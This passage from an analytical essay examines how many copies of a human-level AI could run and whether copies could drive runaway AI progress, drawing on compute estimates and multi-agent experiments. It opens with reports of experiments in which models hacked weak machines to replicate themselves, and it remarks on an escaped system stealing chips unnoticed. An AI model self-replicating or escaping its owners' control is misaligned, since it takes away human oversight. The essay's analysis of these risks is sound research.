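Newer tests have covered the whole sequence. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate in experiments by the research group Palisade rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The target machines had weak defences, though, and the researchers told the models which ones to attack. Models such as Claude and GPT, which run only on servers that their companies control, had no access to their own weights, so they installed an openly available model instead. Palisade also calculated that one model could produce 13,000 replicas in twelve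 hours if it had unlimited targets, but presented this as an upper limit, not a forecast.

In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of self-replication in small models, which could run on poorly protected household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole process, while some stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic thought small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

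It would be harder for a large model to spread unnoticed. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would attract attention. The file for Mistral Large 4 is ten times that size, and each server receiving it would need at least six B200 chips or their equivalent. Copying the file is nearly free for an escaped system, as it is for a company, but running the copy is not. The system would have to rent or steal the chips without its owners finding out.

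## How many copies could run at first, and how fast could the number grow?

An operator can start a new copy of an AI system within minutes, so the size of the first workforce depends on how many chips its owner has and how much of their capacity each copy uses. Published estimates range from about a hundred thousand workers to a few billion. Much of this spread arises because the forecasters counted different chips and defined "worker" differently, rather than because they disagreed about technology.

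### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a single division. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP every second:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work by one copy, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. He points out that 300 million copies, each working for a year, would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

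Three hundred million copy-years is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the chips used for training could run about 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the developer must have had 3.65 times as many chips, which could run nearly 1.2 billion copies.

Karnofsky took his figures for training and running compute from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much compute human-level AI would need. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the report's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the compute that the report expected to be available in 2036. Both choices increase the number of copies, but he says that the report's central estimates would give an even larger number. That can only be true if the report's central estimate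 for training compute is much higher than his figure.

The next table shows how many copy-years the division gives when each input is ten times lower or higher.

| Compute to train | 10¹³ FLOP/s to run | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 billion | 300 million | 30 million |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 30 billion | 3 billion | 300 million |

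The number of copies that could run at first depends on the ratio of the compute used to train the system to the compute needed to run one copy. If both rise tenfold, the number stays the same, but if one rises tenfold and the other falls tenfold, it changes a hundredfold. The more compute it takes to train the first human-level system, the more copies can run at first, because the developer will have needed more chips for training. A system trained with little compute after a lucky discovery would have far fewer chips available to run copies, unless its owner could get hold of other people's.

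The leading models of early 2025 were trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be enough for only 3,000 to 32,000 copy-years at the compute per copy that Karnofsky assumed. But today's models need much less compute to run than he assumed. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight tokens a second, GPT-5 would need only about 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to match that speed. With 10²⁶ FLOP, that makes roughly 600,000 to 4 million copy-years, which is still a very large workforce but at least 80 times smaller than Karnofsky's.

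The gap may close. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP between late 2030 and early 2032, several years before Karnofsky's date of 2036.

The division also treats a chip as equally productive in training and in running a model, which is too optimistic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that they reach 40% of their theoretical speed in training. For running a model, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30%. These figures would reduce Karnofsky's 317 million copy-years to between 40 million and 240 million.

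### Who has the chips on the first day

These calculations depend on a compute overhang, but the developer may not be able to afford to keep using its chips after training. If it rented them and spent 99% of its budget on training, the remaining 1% would pay for only about 3 million copy-years on Karnofsky's figures. A natural reply is that investors who funded the project while it was speculative would gladly invest the same amount again once it had worked.

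AI companies already keep the chips that make up the overhang busy with customers' requests, experiments and the next training run. These chips could run human-level copies only if their owners stopped some of that work. How many chips they would switch over depends on how much more valuable a copy is than the work it replaces.

The number of copies depends on whose chips are counted. In the first days, it depends on the developer's own hardware. If the weights leaked onto the internet, or if the developer could rent nearly every chip in the world, the limit would be the world's total, which is several times larger. The smaller number is the better one for assessing a take-off within days, because contracts for extra hardware take time.

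### Estimates that start from real hardware

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI starts with the chips the company had at the time, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how much training AGI will need. Epoch AI put these at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which about 44%, or 480,000, were running models for users. Allowing for time spent waiting for data, those 480,000 could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for GPT-5 to produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.

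The analysts checked this against the number of messages people were sending ChatGPT, which was probably about 4 billion a day. At four thousand tokens per message, plus another 25% from programs that used OpenAI's models directly, GPT-5 would have been producing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 35 trillion a day with its own models, so the figure seems about the right size.

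The analysts were much less sure how many tokens make up a day's work. Their estimates range from 240,000, based on the speed of human thought, to 8 million, based on software tasks. This spread is the main reason their 90% interval is so wide.

They also tried the older method of dividing the chips' computing power by that of a brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same chips could support only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ would give about a million. For current models, the token methods are clearly better, since they are based on what a model uses to do a task. For a future system that can do everything a person can, it is harder to say which method is better, because nobody has established how many operations a brain performs, and a program that matches a brain could need many more or many fewer.

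Looking two years further ahead, Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading AI company would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and could use 6% of them to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or about 500 words a second. That is roughly one H100-equivalent per copy. He based his calculation for these copies on how fast chips can read their memory, which often limits how fast a model can run.

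The figure depends on chips designed specially for inference and on large improvements in efficiency during 2027. Dean expects those improvements because AI systems are doing the research by then in the *AI 2027* scenario. He calls his forecasts of chip production and ownership informed but uncertain, and says the later parts of his analysis depend much more on the scenario.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI agents could run at once, counting each continuously working session of a model as one agent. Their estimate is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in every leading AI chip. Because this supply limits chip production, they used projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents one chip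 can run. The result is 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable current models, according to a listing of the full report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

An agent running all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Li and Bye therefore equate their agents with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

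| Estimate | Chips counted | What one copy needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those that trained the first human-level system, around 2036 | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 300 million copy-years |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day | 7 million workers |
| Epoch AI, by brain | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About 100,000 workers |
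| Dean | 6% of the leading company's chips in late 2027 | Enough to think at 50 times human speed | 1 million fast copies |
| Li and Bye, best models | Nearly all AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | One continuous session | 33 to 171 million agents |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | Nearly all AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | One continuous session | 1.9 billion agents |

Dean's million copies, running at 50 times human speed without breaks, would do as much thinking as 210 million people with 40-hour jobs. That is within Li and Bye's range for the whole world's chips, although his estimate uses only about 1% of those chips. The difference comes mostly from the efficiency improvements he expects. A company with 15–20% of Li and Bye's chips could run only about 5 to 34 million of their agents.

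The estimates based on real hardware don't give the number of human-level copies there would be. Those by Epoch AI and by Li and Bye concern models that cannot yet do everything a skilled person can, while Dean's concerns a superintelligent AI that nobody has built. But they show that companies will soon have enough chips for a workforce of millions, as long as a human-level system does not need vastly more computing power than current models.

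### Why the first copies might be few and expensive

The first human-level AI may well need a vast amount of computing power for each task. Language models often do better when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or when they attempt a problem many times and pick the best result. A developer might first reach human level by using all such techniques at once, at enormous cost per task. According to Epoch AI, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that recent training methods make new tasks possible for present models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs.

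Suppose each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-5. OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would become 7,000, fewer than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the leading AI companies. The price of their work would also rise a thousandfold. GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer costs $50 to $100. If the same work cost $1,000 to $10,000, almost nobody would use the AI to do an engineer's job.

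Epoch AI replied to Ord that the burden might not last, because the cost of a given level of ability falls rapidly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold each year. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated a faster decline of about 47% every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

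Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese press account, describes the method. The researchers took five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could achieve it at each date, counting both the number of tokens the model used and the price per token. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75%, adjusted for guessing, on a set of doctoral-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, could do so for about a twenty-fifth of a cent per question, a more than 700-fold drop.

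Prices also fall fastest when an ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* puts the average decline at 66% per quarter at first and 32% two years later. The researchers suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early decline reflects smaller profits, and the number of copies the same chips can run rises more slowly than the price falls.

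A thousandfold excess would take about two years and eight months to disappear at 13-fold a year, and three to just over four years at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found. Expensive first copies would therefore be a serious obstacle to an immediate take-off and probably to a fast one, but would matter much less to a slow one. A tenfold excess would be gone within a year or so.

The trend might not carry over to whole jobs. Benchmark questions are short and have clear answers, whereas an employee may work for weeks on something that can go wrong at any stage. Suppose that a task has 20 stages and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. It would complete the task on only 36% of its attempts, so the operator would pay for nearly three attempts on average, and also for someone to check the results. If the AI got each stage right 99% of the time, the average would fall to 1.2 attempts.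 A model with cheap tokens could therefore be expensive to use if it often fails, and the price of a completed task could fall faster than the price of a token as models become more reliable.

Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that a good score is not the same as useful work. Customers' actual savings are also smaller than the figures, because customers do not switch to the cheapest suitable model every time a new one appears.

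### Memory and competing uses

Memory also limits how many copies can run, because each copy's context takes up space, especially on long jobs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens used by agents come from text they have already processed. Processing this text again takes little computation, but the text has to stay in memory. An estimate of the number of copies that counts only arithmetic, like Karnofsky's, can therefore be too high.

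Chip makers have responded by improving memory and the connections between chips faster than arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares chips by how many agents they could serve. According to a Russian press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the measure assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens of stored context that processes about a thousand new tokens per request. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold so far rose 4.6 times by this measure, but only 2.6 times by peak arithmetic. In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the calculated performance. Li expects growth to slow. The GB300 has eight times the capacity of the earlier H200 by this measure, while the next generation should increase capacity about 2.2 times.

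The copies would also have to compete for compute with the company's other work. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating training data, and only 5–10% for running the AIs that do the research. The company could choose a different split, but this one is sensible. If it stopped its experiments to run more researchers, they would have no way to test their ideas, and if it cut off its customers, it would lose the income that pays for the chips.

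### How the number could grow after the first day

An owner who wanted more copies could reassign chips, rent more, build more, or use the chips better.

Reassigning chips is by far the quickest way to add copies, but the owner can do it only once. If a company runs its models on 44% of its chips, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, using all of them would multiply the number of copies by at most 2.3. Pausing one training run for a few days might do little harm, but stopping every run would delay the next model, which might have been cheaper to run.

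Renting chips could add more copies, because even the leading AI developers use a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. A company with 15–20% of the total, the share Dean expects leading companies to have in 2027, could multiply its copies by five to seven if it rented all the rest.

Money might not be much of an obstacle at first. If a copy cost as little to run as GPT-5 and could charge an engineer's rate, one hour's pay would cover at least five more hours of running, and perhaps a hundred. Its owner could therefore outbid nearly anyone else for chips. Two companies with such systems would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whichever won.

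This process has to slow down eventually, because there are only so many chips to rent. As rents rise and more copies compete for the same work, each copy earns less relative to its cost. Chip owners may also have sold their capacity years in advance, and customers need time to find work for the copies and agree to pay for it. A developer may not want to put its most valuable weights on someone else's machines, and a government could forbid it. Some chips would be available within hours, but getting a large part of the world's supply would probably take months.

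Demand could limit the number of copies before the supply of chips does. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected compute served paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend 2.6 to 5.3 trillion dollars a year. AI developers' revenues would reach about 1 trillion dollars by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold each year. A system that could do whole jobs would attract many more customers, but lower prices would reduce the income from each. The owner could also use unsold copies for its own research.

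Building a data centre takes longer, about two years for one that draws a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, so the 6% that runs its million fast copies would need about 0.6 gigawatts. To have a site of that size ready when a discovery was made, the company would have to have ordered it long before.

New chips will keep arriving in the meantime, because companies ordered them earlier. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's older page, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives 3.3 times a year for total capacity since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

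So far, supply has grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast that the world's stock would slightly more than double in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, and that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice OpenAI's entire stock a year earlier.

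Supply-chain shortages may slow this growth. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expect memory makers to meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027. Most of the new factories will not open before 2027 or 2028, and the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the largest producers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Dean thought memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, would be the main limits until 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25.

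Electricity has not stopped the expansion yet. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dean expected all AI data centres to need about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and those in the United States to use around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. That seems feasible, but several more doublings would require a large share of the grid.

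Better software is the only source of growth that could be both large and quick, because an operator can install it on existing chips within hours, though finding the improvement takes time. Since 2023, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by only 49% a year, while the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year. The difference is a factor of almost nine a year, which comes from smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins. If most of it comes from real efficiency, the same chips could run several times as many copies after a year. If copied researchers worked on these improvements, the speedup would depend on the feedback between AI research and better AI.

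Suppose a company has 15% of the world's compute and runs a million human-level copies on 44% of its chips. On the first day, it switches the rest of its chips to running copies, which brings the total to 2.3 million. Over the next three months, it rents another 15% of the world's compute, while new chips and better software arrive at their recent rates, and the number reaches about 10 million. If it keeps its 30% share, it has about 100 million copies after a year.

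This example is optimistic because it assumes that the company gives up its customers and experiments, and that efficiency gains account for all of the fall in prices that better chips don't explain. Still, the number of copies grows a hundredfold in a year even though research doesn't speed up, but it only roughly doubles in the first few days.

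## Would a million copies do the work of a million people?

On paper, a company with millions of copies has a workforce as large as a country's. Premise 4 is that the total work done grows nearly in proportion to the number of copies. How accurate this is depends mostly on whether the copies do many separate jobs or work together on one big one.

A million copies could most easily do the work of a million people if each had a separate job. Copies preparing a million tax returns would hardly need to coordinate, so the last copy would add about as much as the first, as long as there were still returns to prepare. Most human work is also divided into separate jobs. The world's programmers work on many different programs, and a million of them assigned to one program would mostly get in each other's way.

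A sudden take-off also requires a few very large jobs, above all designing better AI, to be finished much sooner than they otherwise would be.

### The part that cannot be divided

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much a job speeds up when some of its steps have to follow one another. If *s* is the share that must be done in sequence and *n* workers split the rest evenly, the job gets faster by a factor of

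1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one worker 1,000 hours, and 5% of it, or 50 hours, has to be done in sequence. A thousand workers can split the other 950 hours and finish in 57 minutes, but the sequential part still takes 50 hours, so the job gets done about 19.6 times faster. A million workers would cut the 57 minutes to under four seconds, but the job would still take just over 50 hours, and no number of workers can make it more than 20 times faster.

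Faster copies can raise the ceiling, though. If each copy works at ten times human speed, the 50 hours become five and the ceiling rises from 20 to 200. Since the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, an owner in a hurry would do better to run fewer, faster copies on the sequential steps. Extra speed only helps with steps that consist of thinking. If the 50 hours are spent waiting for an experiment to finish, faster copies won't shorten the wait.

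### The parallelisation penalty

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job divides perfectly. In practice, workers also duplicate each other's work and spend time keeping each other informed. The exponent λ, which measures the parallelisation penalty, covers all these losses. The table compares its effect with that of Amdahl's law.

| Workers | Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
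|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 16.8 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 19.6 times | 178 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20 times | 32,000 times | 1,000 times |

With λ below 1, each new worker adds less than the one before, but the total keeps growing. So someone can accept quite a severe penalty and still expect a million copies to achieve a great deal.

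The exponent comes from the economics of growth. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, new ideas arrive at this rate:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If growth is steady, knowledge grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as the number of researchers.

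This makes λ very hard to measure. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and knowledge by 2%. These figures fit a λ of 1 if φ is −1, but they also fit a λ of 0.5 if φ is 0. If the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, research would at first go a hundred times faster in the first case and ten times faster in the second. Economists also can't measure knowledge directly and usually infer it from productivity statistics. Many calculations use an assumed value for λ.

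Even a good estimate would apply to research workforces of different people that grew slowly over decades. Nobody has an estimate for a workforce of copies that appears in a week, and that figure could be higher or lower than the human one.

### What copies can do that people cannot

Part of the human penalty should not apply to copies. When a laboratory grows quickly, it tends to hire people less suited to the work than those it already has, and experienced staff spend months teaching them. A copy doesn't have to be recruited or taught, and the thousandth is exactly as good as the first. The operator can also duplicate whichever copy does a job best, along with its context.

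Copies also work through nights and weekends, and they can share their notes. Rival human laboratories often run the same experiment without knowing it, partly because they keep secrets from each other. A single owner of the copies could list everything they had tried, though the list might soon be too long for one copy to read.

### The same blind spots

Despite these advantages, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they share its knowledge and habits. This problem is much smaller in human workforces.

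Suppose a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. Three reviewers who make mistakes independently will all miss a given fault only once in a thousand cases. If they have identical blind spots, they will all miss it once in ten cases, and the second and third reviews add nothing. The same applies to repeated attempts at a hard problem. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of fifty copies will succeed. But if they all lack the necessary idea, all fifty will fail.

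Statisticians have a formula for the less extreme cases. If *n* equally good estimates have a correlation of ρ between their errors, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent advisers, and so are a million.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how alike language models' answers are. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. To compare the answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On their similarity scale, two identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Among the 25 models they describe most fully, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from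 two different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

These scores exaggerate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one question will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions do. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

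In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time and saw two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found rivers in 80.5% of the answers, followed by many rarer comparisons. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the answers they had paid people to write came from language models.

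They also tested whether different instructions would make the answers more varied. When they told the models to behave like a poet known for startling images, the wording became much more varied and the most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers, but the number of different ideas barely changed. Without the poet's instructions, the answers on a topic were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 3.3 ideas. The figure was 4.0 with the instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These counts are also rough, because many answers fitted no single idea.

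A million copies given the same open-ended question would therefore produce far fewer than a million ideas. This matters a great deal for research but very little for preparing tax returns. It matters less when the copies have different information, as they would on most real projects. A workforce built from several companies' models might be more varied, but Jiang and colleagues found that different models also resemble each other, which suggests the added variety would not remove the problem.

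### Experiments with small teams

An AI agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator handed out tasks and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some debate. The researchers tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave the teams and the single agents the same total computing budget.

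The teams did best at financial analysis. One agent could read news and regulations while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. With this arrangement, the success rate rose from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

Teams did worst at a planning task in Minecraft, in which an agent has to craft objects from materials. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team would send one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and would use much of its budget on messages about these steps. Single agents succeeded 57% of the time and teams 17% to 35%, a relative drop of 39% to 70%.

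On programming tasks, the teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents, but each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so the smaller differences mean little. Averaged over everything, teams and single agents did almost equally well. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. A human-level system could do far more than 45% of ordinary tasks alone, so its owner would usually do better to give each copy its own task than to have several share one.

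Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing power among more agents, whereas an owner with spare chips would give each new copy its own, so their results have limited bearing on the copying argument. Extra copies could be worth having even if they used computing power less efficiently. Communication is still a concern, because the number of steps a team took grew much faster than its size. By the researchers' formula, a team of ten would need about 157 steps where a single agent needed seven. They tested teams of nine at most, so the formula may not hold for larger ones.

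In a newer experiment, reported in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens they used. Up to about eight agents, the total rose more slowly than the number of agents. Beyond that it rose faster, so a group of 32 used more tokens per agent than a group of eight building the same application. The token counts don't show whether the larger groups finished sooner or wrote better programs. Wu and colleagues then tried a stricter organisation, with fixed roles and a coordinator. It matched other methods in quality and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

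None of these teams has anywhere near a million members. A workforce that large would presumably need managers, who could also be copies. If each manager could oversee ten others, a million workers would need 111,111 managers in six layers. That adds only 11% to the number of copies. The main drawback is that news of a problem at the bottom would have to pass through six summaries, each of which leaves something out, before it reached the top.

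### A compiler and a translation

In each of two large programming projects in 2026, dozens of copies worked on one product for days. Anthropic employees ran both projects with the company's Claude models and wrote the accounts themselves.

The first was a C compiler, a program that translates code written in C into instructions a chip can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote one from scratch in two weeks for just under 20,000 dollars. The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file, and if two claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second agent choose again.

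At first this worked well, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system. That was one enormous task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

Carlini solved this by dividing the task again. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the result worked, the fault had to lie in a file outside the new compiler's share. Each agent could then search a different set of files and work on a different bug. The new compiler eventually built a working Linux, though towards the end new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini could not get the agents to fix several remaining faults.

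The copies did not do this without him, and perhaps could not have. He writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the result, and thought that design and judgement become more important when AI automates coding.

The second project was larger. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and monitored them himself. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the work would have cost about $165,000.

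The copies interfered with each other's work within two minutes. One put everybody's unfinished changes aside, another brought them back, and then one reset the shared files. Sumner banned the commands they had used and divided the copies among four separate versions of the code. The computer also slowed them down, since one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

When the first Rust version produced about 16,000 errors, the copies worked on them in groups of four. One fixed errors, two looked for faults in its work, and the last applied the corrections. Only a quarter of the copies were therefore writing the first version of each fix, while the rest were needed to make the fixes reliable. The reviewers were copies of the same model, but they saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs, so copies with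 the same weights don't share every oversight. Still, 19 known faults reached the new version before the team fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, a kind of mistake that the writer and reviewer would be likely to share.

The end of the job was also harder to divide among the copies than the beginning. Two days after the first full run of the tests, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. There were then more copies than files to repair, and the last tests took several more days. Anthropic has since used the new version in its programming tool Claude Code, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation.

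Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the work. If so, the 64 copies worked at the pace of about 100 engineers. Each copy matched about one and a half engineers, mostly because it never stopped. Epoch AI equates 240,000 tokens with a day of human thought, so the 690 million tokens the copies wrote would equal nearly 2,900 working days. Three engineers work perhaps 750 days in a year, so counting tokens would have overstated the work about fourfold.

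This remarkable result supports premise 4 for at least some large jobs, but the project was close to an ideal case. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, its 1,448 files provided a natural way to divide the work, and the copies could find their mistakes using a test suite with over a million checks. A project to design something new has none of these at the start. Neither Carlini nor Sumner repeated his project with a single copy, so nobody can calculate λ from their results.

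### A thousand von Neumanns

In one online exchange about the copying argument, a participant imagined billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who could clone themselves at will and think faster than people. A critic called such arguments "quite fantastical" because they ignore the economics. The critic argued that groups of people achieve more than individuals because they specialise, so identical von Neumanns would be of little use until most had retrained. The first human-level systems would also be better than people at some things and worse at others.

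The reply was that von Neumann would learn quickly. Modern databases did not exist in his lifetime, but he would soon have become good at them. To build a chemical factory, he could make a dozen copies of himself and have one study chemical engineering for a few months, another accounting and a third industrial automation. More likely, somebody would already be selling a copy that had learned accounting.

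The critic agreed that this was possible but insisted that retraining takes time, so the copies would not transform society instantly. The other side conceded that the change would not be instant and said they had meant a couple of years. A delay of centuries would have changed their view, but they thought a few years would make little difference.

By the end, the two held similar views. If the copies have to spend months learning new trades, the critic's point rules out a take-off within days. It is a much weaker objection to a slower one, because the delay does not grow with the number of copies. Ten thousand human accountants must each study accounting, but only one copy has to, and the owner can then duplicate it 10,000 times. Today's language models would have less to learn than von Neumann would, since their training already covers both databases and accounting. They would still have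 to learn whatever nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory runs, and a copy that has learned one factory may know little about the next.

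## Could copied AI researchers set off runaway progress in AI?

Premise 5 is that the copies' research on AI would let the same chips run more copies, make each copy a better researcher, or both, and that these gains would quickly compound.

Neither loop needs new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. Software here means everything except the chips, including the network's design, the training methods and data, and the programs that let a finished model use tools.

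Eth and Davidson expect the copies to speed up research whether or not runaway progress follows. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and that a workforce equal to millions of top researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. It is less clear whether progress would then keep accelerating or gradually slow down.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

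Every improvement enlarges the workforce but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. A simple model compares the two effects. If *A* is the level of the software and *L* is the number of copies doing research, then

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(−β) × *L*^λ

The exponent λ measures the parallelisation penalty, as before. The exponent β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better, and equals 1 − φ in Jones's model.

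If software twice as good can run twice as many copies, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). The growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the next three take 26, 23 and 20 days. If λ is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the next three take 37, 45 and 56 days.

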